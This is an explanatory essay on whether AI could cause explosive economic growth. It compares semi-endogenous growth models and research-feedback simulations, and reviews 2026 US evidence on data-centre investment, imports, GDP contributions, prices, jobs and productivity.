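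In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) split growth into the effective number of researchers and their productivity, and compared the two across many industries, products and firms. They found that ideas were getting harder to find everywhere they looked. In the published version, Bloom and colleagues (2020) report that doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means the productivity of chip research has fallen by about 95 percent.

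In the long run, ideas grow λ ÷ (1 − φ) times as fast as research input. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate from Bloom and colleagues that puts this ratio at about 0.32 for US TFP. Jones and Tonetti use the same evidence to set λ to 1 and φ to −2, which makes the ratio one third. At that ratio, research input must grow by 3 percent a year to keep ideas growing by 1 percent.

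If research input suddenly doubles and then keeps growing by 3 percent a year, the stock of ideas, A, grows twice as fast at first. As ideas accumulate, new ones become harder to find, and growth is back to 1 percent once A³ is twice as high as it would have been without the doubling. A lasting doubling of research input therefore raises A by about 26 percent, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. The table shows the same calculation for larger increases.

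| Research input multiplied by | Growth of ideas at first | Growth of ideas after ten years | Extra ideas after ten years | Extra ideas eventually |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2% | 1.6% | +8% | +26% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.0% | +49% | +115% |
| 100 | 100% | 3.8% | +199% | +364% |

A hundred times as much research would make the economy far richer, but after a decade ideas would be growing by less than 4 percent a year. Growth can stay fast only if research input keeps growing fast.

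The ratio of one third is an average for the whole economy, and the ratio for chips is much higher. If chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled more than 22 times, while an 18-fold increase in researchers is about four doublings. Each doubling of research input came with about five doublings of chip density. Ideas for chips do get harder to find, but each improvement is so large that the research has still produced very large gains.

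Higher GDP currently does little to increase the number of researchers. If GDP rises by 10 percent and research keeps its share of GDP, research budgets also rise by 10 percent. But researchers' salaries rise by roughly the same amount, so the larger budget hires about as many people as before. If AI can do the research, a larger budget could buy more of it, because chip prices need not rise with wages.

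### When labour can be built like capital

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses a thought experiment to explain why this matters. Copying every factory and worker in the economy would double output without any new ideas, because the copies could use the same designs as the originals. With better ideas as well, output would more than double, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

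Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if the economy can use its output to produce more of every important input. It can already produce more capital this way and, through research, more ideas. It can't produce more workers this way, but if AI systems and robots could do workers' jobs, it could produce more of those instead.

Erdil and Besiroglu, whose paper is the Epoch AI review discussed earlier, put this into a formula. If machines do all the work, output is

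Y = A × K^b

where b is 1 if doubling the capital stock doubles output. Suppose output rises by 1 percent, and spending on capital and research rises with it. Capital then eventually grows by 1 percent and ideas by 0.32 percent, which together raise output by another b + 0.32 percent. Growth accelerates if this is more than 1, so b has to be above 0.68.

Growth can therefore accelerate even if production depends on scarce natural resources. If 5 percent of income goes to land and minerals, b is 0.95 and the sum is 1.27. But that share can rise. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between capital and the resource, it would pass 32 percent once the capital stock was about nine times as large, and growth would then stop accelerating unless new ideas also saved resources.

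Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that growth could exceed 30 percent a year without any new ideas. They estimate that computing hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. If AI running on this hardware could replace an average US worker, an economy that invested 20 percent of its output would grow that fast. They leave out the cost of robot bodies and assume that depreciation is far below 30 percent a year. If chips depreciate by 25 percent a year and other capital by 5 percent, the required investment share rises to about 32 percent. Some East Asian countries have saved more than that, so depreciation weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it.

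### The evidence from history

Davidson supports the increasing-returns argument with long-run growth data. The annual growth rate of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, but only a few hundred years to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. According to idea-based theories, growth accelerated because more ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas.

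The feedback loop between output and population broke around 1880, when families in rich countries began having fewer children even though incomes were rising, a change economists call the demographic transition. More output now made people richer but no longer led to more people, and growth in output per person settled at about 2 percent a year in the leading economies. On this account, AI systems would play the role that population growth once did, since an economy could build more of them as it grew.

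A simple curve fits the record of world output back to 10,000 BCE fairly well and, if extended, reaches infinite output in 2047. A statistical version by the researcher David Roodman gives a median date of 2043 for the first year of growth above 30 percent, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson does not trust these dates because the models assume that population still grows with output. The models also overestimate growth since 1900, as would be expected if the demographic transition had broken the link between output and population growth.

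The evidence for the older loop is mixed. In a 1993 paper, Michael Kremer compared five regions long isolated from one another and found that their technology levels in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. A perfect match would occur by chance only once in 120 cases, though five regions is a small sample. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than Roodman's model predicted, and many economists instead think some structural change caused a single step up in growth at that time. Premodern data are too uncertain to settle the matter.

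Erdil and Besiroglu point out that semi-endogenous theory also fits more recent history. World economic growth stopped accelerating in the mid-twentieth century, as population growth slowed. The highest long-run economic growth rates have also been about the same as the highest population growth rates. They accept that institutions may explain part of the record. If so, adding AI workers might raise growth by less than the theory predicts.

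The same theory is also a reason to expect slower growth without AI. Davidson thinks there is about a 75 percent chance that semi-endogenous growth models explain the recent past, and in these models growth falls as population growth slows. If research input grew by only 1 percent a year instead of 3, ideas would eventually grow by a third of a percent a year. Part of AI's contribution may therefore be to prevent a slowdown.

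One objection to explosive growth is that most economists don't expect it. In a survey that Davidson cites, the experts' average forecast for growth in income per person to 2100 was 2.1 percent a year, and all of them saw at least a 90 percent chance that growth would be below 5 percent. But the experts were shown growth figures only for the twentieth century, and the survey had no questions about advanced AI. Another objection, that no part of the economy has grown explosively, looks weaker than it did in 2021. Capital spending by the five largest AI investors has grown by nearly 50 percent a year since 2022, although spending is an input and a poor measure of the value produced.

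Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Davidson tentatively put the probability at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrived.

### Feedback between kinds of research

AI could speed up some kinds of research long before it can do all the work in the economy. AI companies already use AI in their own research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) examines when automating research in this way could make growth accelerate without limit. In the paper's model, research takes place in a network of sectors, and progress or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better chips allow more software experiments, and better AI software can help design chips.

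Davidson and colleagues call this the technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

A simplified example shows how the condition works, though most of the link strengths in it are made up. Suppose AI does all software research, and each doubling of research input eventually improves software by 0.8 doublings. If AI's effective compute doubles, AI can do twice as much software research, which adds another 0.8 doublings of effective compute. That gain leads to a further 0.64 doublings, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, so progress from this loop eventually stops.

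Suppose AI also does 5 percent of chip research and 5 percent of the work in the rest of the economy, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. Doubling effective compute then raises chip research by 0.05 doublings. If the returns to that research are similar to the historical returns for chip density, chips improve by 0.25 doublings. GDP also rises by 0.05 doublings, or 3.5 percent, which funds a proportional increase in the number of chips.

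| Source of feedback | Share of the work done by AI | Doublings gained per doubling of input | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software research | 100% | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Chip research | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| Buying more chips out of a larger GDP | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Total | | | 1.10 |

The total is above 1, so each round of progress is larger than the one before. A little automation of chip research is enough to push it above 1 because the returns to chip research are so high. GDP growth contributes very little at this stage, and would become a powerful source of feedback only once AI did much more of the economy's ordinary work.

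In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, the point at which growth in the model becomes infinite, within six years. The six years begin when AI is doing all software research, so the simulation does not predict the date of a singularity. The result also depends on the strength of returns to software research, which is hard to measure.

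Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, which draws on earlier mathematical work by two of its authors, roughly estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating progress: about 50 percent for better software alone, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for the production of more chips. The chip production loop is the most likely but probably also the slowest, because a chip factory takes around two years to build, while new software can spread in days.

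Bottlenecks could still break these loops. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, rather than 1 as in the example, even perfect automation of 5 percent of a sector's tasks would raise its output by only about 5 percent. Small amounts of automation outside software therefore do much less if the remaining tasks limit output.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over tasks fast enough, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. At an elasticity of 0.3, if the share of research tasks that need people shrinks by 20 percent a year and machines are plentiful, each researcher's output grows by about 29 percent a year, compared with 2.4 percent at the historical pace of automation.

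Some bottlenecks are harder to avoid in this way. Better researchers can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and testing a new way to make chips requires a production line. These constraints matter less for software, which is one reason to expect automated research to advance fastest there.

### Jones and Tonetti's simulation

Jones and Tonetti reach a much more moderate result with a model that also contains both loops. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research. A constant share of GDP goes to research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. In the January 2026 draft, a 1 percent increase in ideas makes machines 6.35 percent more productive at each task and people 0.5 percent more productive.

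Jones and Tonetti start the simulation in 2020, with income per person growing by 1.4 percent a year. The table compares their main case with a variant in which AI also causes a one-time, permanent 25 percent increase in research productivity.

| Year | Growth, main case | Income compared with trend | Growth, 25% higher research productivity | Income compared with trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
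| 2040 | 1.8% | +4% | 2.7% | +22% |
| 2060 | 2.4% | +19% | 3.6% | +73% |
| 2080 | 3.1% | +55% | 4.9% | +205% |
| 2100 | 4.3% | +145% | 7.3% | +671% |

The variant adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth over the first twenty years. Ideas initially grow by 1.25 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and because new ideas have such a large effect on machines, machines improve about 1.6 percentage points faster. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the 25 percent increase in idea growth is somewhat arbitrary. The main case already includes the help AI would give research if automation continued as it has in the past, so the variant represents a break with that history.

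In the simulation, income follows almost the same path for the first 75 years whether or not AI eventually takes over every task. Growth later explodes if AI does take over every task, but if 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth finally falls to 0.5 percent, the rate at which people get better at their work.

### Why an explosion can take 178 years

The strength of the loop in this model is

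Φ = (λ ÷ (1 − φ)) × (θₗ + (capital share ÷ labour share) × θₖ)

where θₗ and θₖ are the percentages by which people and machines improve when ideas grow by 1 percent. In the January draft, this is

Φ = 1/3 × (0.5 + (0.37 ÷ 0.63) × 6.35) ≈ 1.40

If output rises by 1 percent, so does research spending, and the stock of ideas eventually grows by a third of a percent. This makes people about 0.2 percent better at their tasks and machines 2.1 percent better. The machines' gain is weighted by the capital share divided by the labour share, because machines do only part of the work but their improvement also leads to more investment. In the end, output rises by another 1.4 percent, more than the original 1 percent.

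Growth therefore accelerates without limit, but it starts slowly. In a simplified version of the model, the growth rate is proportional to output raised to the power Φ − 1, or 0.4. Output then has to become almost six times as large before the growth rate doubles. Starting from 1.4 percent, this takes 89 years. The next doubling of the growth rate takes about 45 years, the one after that 22, and so on. The total is

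1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth) = 1 ÷ (0.40 × 0.014) ≈ 178 years

A strong loop can thus take generations to matter if it begins with slow growth.

With the lower elasticity and slower machine improvement in Jones and Tonetti's March 2026 draft, Φ falls to 0.95, and growth no longer explodes in the case based on US private business. It approaches a steady rate instead:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

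With population growing by 1 percent a year, this gives 19 percent, but the exact figure means little because it is so sensitive to Φ. It would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90 and 99 percent if Φ were 0.99.

The next few decades look similar in both drafts. Income in 2060 is 13 percent above trend in the March draft, compared with 19 percent in the January draft. The 13 percent gain may come later than 2060, because the March draft also has growth rising only from 2.0 to 2.5 percent by 2075, and at that pace the gain would probably take until 2070 or later. Over this century, whether Φ is slightly above or below 1 matters less than the starting speed.

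Some of the acceleration comes from outside the loop. To match the historical data, Jones and Tonetti include a catch-all term for other influences on productivity. It starts at −1.5 percent a year in January and −0.6 percent in March, then slowly fades to zero. As this drag fades, growth rises even if automation does not speed up. In the March case based on private business, the fading drag could account for much of the half-point increase in growth by 2075.

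The March draft also simulates a case in which machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, which makes Φ 2.06. Income per person grows by 4.2 percent a year at the start, more than 6 percent by 2030 and almost 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The simplified formula predicts that this would take 23 years, but in the full simulation weak links delay it to about 40. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a later run of this fast case in which growth reaches 13 percent around 2040.

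The US economy has not followed the fast path so far, since private business output grew by only 2.6 percent in 2025. But the path's start date is arbitrary, so a similar acceleration could begin later.

### Why the answers differ

Much of the gap between six years and 178 comes from the growth rate when the loop begins. Jones and Tonetti's loop runs through the whole economy, which initially grows by 1.4 percent a year. AI itself is improving much faster. In Epoch AI's GATE model, effective compute initially grows by about 40 percent a year even without new chips. Putting 40 percent into the simplified formula, with the same Φ of 1.40, gives a singularity in about six years. The close match with Davidson and colleagues is partly luck, since their model has its own feedback strengths.

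The two analyses also start from very different levels of automation. Davidson and colleagues examine what happens once AI does all software research. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, machines take over the remaining tasks gradually, starting at 1.7 percent of them a year in the private business case and 4 percent in the computer case. Both analyses could be right if software research is fully automated decades before most other work. Jones argues that faster economic growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

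The assumed returns to research differ less than the one-third ratio suggests. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, doubling research input eventually makes machines about four times as productive at each task, and in the March computer case about ten times. The main difference is where the gains go. Jones and Tonetti have one stock of ideas for the whole economy, and research funding grows only as fast as GDP. In a network of research sectors, AI companies can use better software and chips directly to develop even better ones, without waiting for the rest of the economy to grow. (The Anthropic Institute's scenarios leave out this channel, which helps explain why research adds so little growth in them.)

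The elasticity of substitution between tasks affects both models, but its largest effect may come after the research is done. A research explosion will lead to explosive economic growth only if the new ideas include ways to automate the weak links in the rest of the economy and someone builds the machines to do it.

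## What AI investment has done to GDP so far

Building data centres affects GDP now by adding to demand for construction work and equipment, while using AI adds to productive capacity later, if it lets people and machines produce more. In US data for 2026, the demand effect is smaller than the spending would suggest, and there is very little effect on capacity.

The demand effect depends on how fast investment rises. Suppose AI investment goes from 1 to 2 percent of GDP in a year, and US firms use idle workers to meet all the added demand. GDP growth is then about 1 point higher that year. If investment stays at 2 percent of GDP, the boost to growth ends, and if it drops back to 1 percent, growth is about 1 point lower for a year. When few workers are idle, the initial boost is smaller because builders and electricians have to leave other projects.

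### The size of the build-out

Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts investment in data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from an average of 0.7 percent in 2015 to 2022. Not all of this investment is for AI, since companies were already buying plenty of computers for other purposes before 2023. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz 2026) estimates that AI accounted for about 0.8 percent of GDP, out of about 1.5 percent for all computing infrastructure.

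The national accounts have no separate line for AI, so these figures are estimates. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending to the present and counts any spending above it as AI investment. It then adds official data on data centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. The trend comparison would count a surge in office computers as AI investment, and it would miss AI servers that companies bought in place of ordinary ones.

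More recent data show a larger build-out. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman uses official figures up to the third quarter of 2026 to estimate that spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP, or $840 billion a year. Spending above the earlier trend is 1.3 percent of GDP, and Furman expects it to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year. Furman's estimate is higher than Epoch AI's partly because it uses a broader definition, which includes all communications equipment.

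Companies plan to spend much more. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that projects in the pipeline would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year. That would be a larger share of the economy than the US spent on its canal, railway, electricity, motorway or telecommunications booms. The projects also require 183 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt, so delays in getting power or equipment could postpone much of the spending.

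### Why an imported chip adds nothing to GDP

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. Suppose a company builds a data centre in the US, spending $70 million on imported servers and $30 million on the building and power supply from US firms. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $70 million, so US GDP rises by $30 million.

GDP calculations subtract imported servers because the investment figure already includes them, and GDP covers only what the United States produced. The subtraction therefore does not mean that imports make the economy smaller. Once the data centre is running, its services count as US production wherever the servers came from. Importing servers weakens the effect of AI investment on demand without reducing its effect on capacity.

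Furman assumes that 75 percent of the above-trend spending is imported, based on import shares of about 90 percent for computers, 80 percent for communications equipment and 10 percent for construction. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), estimates that about half of data centre investment is imported, according to a Chinese news summary, 金融界's *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). The estimates probably differ partly because they include different amounts of construction. In Van Nieuwerburgh's typical AI campus, two thirds of the cost is computing equipment and one third is property and power. Applying Furman's percentages for computers and construction to that mix gives an imported share of 63 percent.

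Imports of AI-related products grew by 73 percent after 2023, while other imports grew by 3 percent, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study cited in Fortune (2026).

Some of the value in these imports is American. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) illustrates this with a made-up example. Nvidia designs a chip in the United States, pays a foreign factory $10,000 to make it, and sells it to a foreign server maker for $40,000. A US company then buys it as part of a server for $50,000. Nvidia has added $30,000 of value, but US customs records no export because the chip was already abroad when Nvidia sold it.

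| Per chip | If the statistics included Nvidia's work | As recorded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US investment | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| US exports | +$30,000 | 0 |
| US imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Effect on GDP | +$30,000 | 0 |

Epoch AI estimates that this gap lowered measured GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the previous year. It uses Nvidia's US operating income as a reasonable but inexact stand-in for the missing value. Its projection that the gap could approach 2 points a year by the end of 2028 is much less reliable, because it assumes that Nvidia's profits keep growing exponentially.

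### Why estimates run from zero to 65 percent of growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3 percent in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4 percent. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) attributed most of the pickup in that estimate to businesses adding to their inventories, so the faster growth was not a sign that AI had raised productivity.

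Chinn (2026) reports in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* that "core GDP", which covers household consumption and private fixed investment, grew even faster, at 5.8 percent. Core GDP is a useful guide to demand, but it does not subtract imports, so a surge in spending on imported servers raises it directly. Forecasts based on early data put growth in both measures at 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter.

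The highest recent estimate of AI's contribution comes from the investment firm Apollo. Its *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* estimates that AI investment added 1.3 percentage points to GDP growth over three quarters, out of a total of about 2 percent. Both figures are cumulative, so 2 percent corresponds to an annual rate of about 2.7 percent. Software and computers contributed the most.

Apollo apparently counts all the investment, including imported equipment. Counting this way, Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimates that technology investment accounts for 44 to 50 percent of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026, depending on how much equipment and construction the measure includes. This is broadly similar to Apollo's result.

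Menzie Chinn estimates AI's contribution to growth by subtracting imports of computers and semiconductors from investment in computers and software. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the two roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. An earlier Econbrowser post, *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP*, found that they had also roughly cancelled out before the second quarter, but not in that quarter. The calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which is mostly domestic, and subtracts chips that go into other products, so the true contribution is probably somewhat above zero.

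These calculations divide up the growth that happened and do not estimate how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Furman made this point about his own widely quoted figure that information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, while making up 4 percent of GDP (Fortune, 2025). He added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more.

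In his November 2026 estimate, Furman tries to include such reactions. He runs the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model, a set of 284 equations describing the US economy, with and without the data centre spending above its earlier trend. The extra spending starts in mid-2024 and reaches 1.3 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. About 1 point of that goes to imports, which leaves 0.3 points for US producers. In the model, people who earn more from the boom also spend more, while the Federal Reserve raises interest rates, which discourages other spending. On net, GDP is about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the extra data centre spending.

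In the simulations Furman describes in *What If?*, including the rise in AI-related share prices raises the total to 0.6 percent, because shareholders spend some of their gains. The unemployment rate is then 0.3 percentage points lower, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate is about 0.35 percentage points higher.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
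| Apollo | AI investment, mainly software and computers, apparently including imports | Three quarters | No growth in this investment, everything else unchanged | 1.3 points of about 2 percent growth |
| Chinn on Econbrowser | Investment in computers and software, minus imports of computers and chips | Third quarter of 2026 | No growth in either, everything else unchanged | About zero |
| Furman, build-out only | Computers, communications equipment and data centres above trend, minus imports | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Spending on its old trend, with interest rates and other spending adjusting | GDP 0.3 percent higher |
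| Furman, with share prices | The same, plus AI stock market gains | Same | The same, without the gains | GDP 0.6 percent higher |

Apollo and Furman both report a figure of 1.3, but this is a coincidence, because Apollo's is a contribution to growth over three quarters and Furman's is the level of extra spending as a share of GDP. The estimates also differ in that only Apollo and Chinn include software. Furman's totals come to between 0.13 and 0.27 percentage points of growth a year when spread over the roughly nine quarters since mid-2024.

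Furman's method comes closest to showing how much larger the boom has made the economy, but his estimate may be too low. He acknowledges that FRB/US tends to produce small effects, partly because its equations reflect calmer times. The Nvidia gap alone is about as large as his estimate for the entire build-out, although it includes chips Nvidia sells abroad. Furman also leaves out productivity gains, which he thinks are beginning to appear but are small and debatable.

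Other kinds of investment have meanwhile weakened. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Construction of offices, factories and other business buildings, excluding data centres and power, fell 13 percent in a year. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data centre investment pushes interest rates up but that lower housing investment offsets this for now. AI may be taking funds and workers from other projects, though interest rates have also risen for other reasons. So far, the boom has not raised every kind of capital, which the growth models predict will happen when AI makes the whole economy more productive.

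In Furman's simulation, GDP is 0.45 percent higher by the end of 2028 if the extra spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, and 0.7 percent higher if the spending instead grows by another half a percent of GDP every year. If both the build-out and the stock market gains ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second.

### Adoption, prices, jobs and productivity

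Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far, though they expect large and lasting effects eventually. They attribute the rise in US productivity growth in recent years mostly to factors that were present before generative AI spread. Their paper came out in November 2026, but they did most of the analysis in June.

Limited use is one likely reason. According to 金融界, surveys in the paper show that more than 40 percent of US workers used AI at work by early 2026, but only about 10 percent used it every day. The share of firms using AI is about 20 percent in the Census Bureau's survey and 58 to 78 percent in others, depending on the question's wording and the firms covered. Firms typically use AI in a few departments, such as marketing or IT, and relatively little in research and development, where it could add most to long-run growth.

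*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that measured productivity gains were smaller than the gains the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mostly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. The task-based formula leaves out gains from innovation and higher demand.

AI investment has affected prices sooner than productivity. Memory chips, storage devices and circuit boards have become more expensive. Consumer prices in a category that includes computers, software, and audio and video equipment rose by nearly 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling by about 3 percent a year over the previous three years. Carollo and colleagues find that AI has affected prices enough to raise overall inflation. Because equipment prices are higher, part of the growth in AI spending buys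 no additional computing, and other firms pay more for their computers.

The effects on jobs are small and mixed, except for young workers. In one study the paper cites, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Most of the decline seems to come from slower hiring, and very little from large layoffs. Young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so the decline hardly affects total employment.

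*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a separate Federal Reserve note, compares labour productivity in industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the highly exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services. But the trend in each group has stayed much the same over time, which suggests that AI has not yet made a large difference.

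### What GDP may miss

AI output is growing enormously by some measures. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, ask what GDP would look like if all US data centres and AI research were on a separate island. The island produces AI services and new models, and it imports electricity and human labour from the rest of the economy. For 2025 they estimate:

| Part of "AI GDP" | Billions of dollars |
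| --- | --- |
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | 164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour | −11.3 |
| Total | 250.7 |

That is about 0.8 percent of US GDP, roughly the size of the US airline industry's revenue. The total has grown by about 145 percent a year since 2023, before adjusting for prices and quality.

To adjust for quality, Korinek and McKelvey track the lowest price of AI output at a given level of performance on standard tests. The price per token, a fragment of text about a word long, falls by 97 percent a year. Newer models give longer answers, which reduces the effective decline to 94 percent, so a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI output each year. Spending on this output rose 2.4-fold, so the quantity rose about 39-fold. With training included and electricity and labour subtracted, real AI GDP grew by about 2,600 percent in both 2024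 and 2025.

A more recent estimate by Epoch AI shows a similar price decline, with the cost of a given level of performance falling 13-fold a year since 2023. The dollar figures are less certain, because Korinek and McKelvey infer spending from electricity use and chip rental prices. They also assume that half of all computing goes to training and research, and that AI services sell for 1.5 times the cost of the computing.

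Almost none of this growth appears in GDP, and most of it should not appear there. When a law firm uses AI to review contracts, GDP includes the legal services that clients buy, and the AI is an input to those services. If the AI becomes 16 times better on a test but the firm produces the same legal work with the same staff, the economy has not grown. If the firm completes more cases, GDP should rise without any adjustment for AI.

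Korinek and McKelvey calculate that GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 percentage points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI had passed directly into final goods and services. They present this as an upper bound and do not argue that mismeasurement already distorts headline GDP much. AI test scores may also overstate how useful the improvements are. But free chatbots benefit people while adding little or nothing to recorded sales.

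Today, competition between AI models pushes prices down almost as fast as output grows. If AI becomes able to replace workers outright, its price may instead depend on what people would charge for the same work. Prices could then fall more slowly, and more of the growth in AI output would show up in GDP, perhaps suddenly.

### Why slow and fast paths look alike today

Both cautious and optimistic models would predict small effects on productivity for 2026. The three scenarios for 2030 by Korinek and colleagues all start with AI doing about 1.4 percent of the economy's work and raising productivity on that work by 35 to 57 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, the task-based formula gives a total TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, or about 0.1 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. A gain of that size would not be visible in official TFP growth,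 which fell by 0.7 percentage points between 2024 and 2025.

The question may still be open in a year or two. The table applies the same formula to two simple paths. On the slow path, AI's share of work rises steadily to 4 percent by the start of 2030, and AI raises productivity by 35 percent each time it is used. On the fast path, the share doubles every year and the productivity gain is 57 percent.

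| Year to the middle of | AI's share of work, slow path | Extra TFP growth, slow path | AI's share of work, fast path | Extra TFP growth, fast path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 2.1% | 0.1 points | 2.8% | 0.4 points |
| 2028 | 2.9% | 0.1 points | 5.6% | 0.8 points |
| 2029 | 3.6% | 0.1 points | 11.2% | 1.5 points |

In the first year the paths differ by about a quarter of a percentage point, much less than the ordinary variation in TFP growth. By the third year the difference is 1.4 points, which would be hard to miss. The fast path could take longer to detect if the benefits are delayed. Firms often have to retrain staff and reorganise before they benefit from a new technology, and the statistics record much of that effort as a cost without counting the skills and new ways of working it produces.

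We can't tell from rapid investment which path the economy is on either. *Transformative AI*, Korinek's (2026) slides for a Bank of England talk, lists money, chips, talent and energy flowing into AI, along with fast progress in AI itself, as early symptoms of an economic take-off. All of these are visible in 2026, but investment would also be rapid if investors were too optimistic. The later symptoms are more informative, and include rapid progress in other sciences, a fall in the value of cognitive work, and rapid economic growth.

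### Data that would tell them apart

The difference should appear first in AI's share of work across tasks, because AI can raise productivity only once people use it. The number of firms using AI is a poor guide because most use it for only a few tasks. Better evidence would be the share of working hours or tasks in which people use AI, how much of that work AI does alone, and whether its use is spreading to research.

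Productivity growth is the most direct test of AI's effect, but one good year would be weak evidence. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries with high and low exposure to AI. Recessions and other shocks that hit all industries would partly cancel out in this comparison. It could still miss some gains because statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue, so measured output may be too low if AI makes a service cheaper.

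Returns on AI capital would show whether the build-out is profitable. Furman's figure for above-trend spending, 1.3 percent of GDP, is about $430 billion a year. For chips, Wachter and Wachter use a requirement that each dollar spent earn 40 cents a year after running costs. If all the spending had to meet that requirement, one year's spending would have to earn about $170 billion annually, slightly more than Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of all US sales of AI services in 2025. Buildings can earn less each year because they last longer than chips, but revenue still has to grow very quickly. Rental prices for older chips are another useful sign, since they would fall if companies had built more than customers needed. A slowdown in investment would be harder to interpret, because companies also cut spending once they have enough capacity.

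Finally, capital's share of income should rise if machines are taking over work on a large scale. It has risen, but largely in line with an older trend, and high profits at chipmakers could push it up further without any automation elsewhere. Nvidia's US profits count in national income even though most of the value behind them isn't counted in GDP. A rising capital share in the industries that use AI, together with faster productivity growth there, would be much stronger evidence of automation than a rise in the national average.
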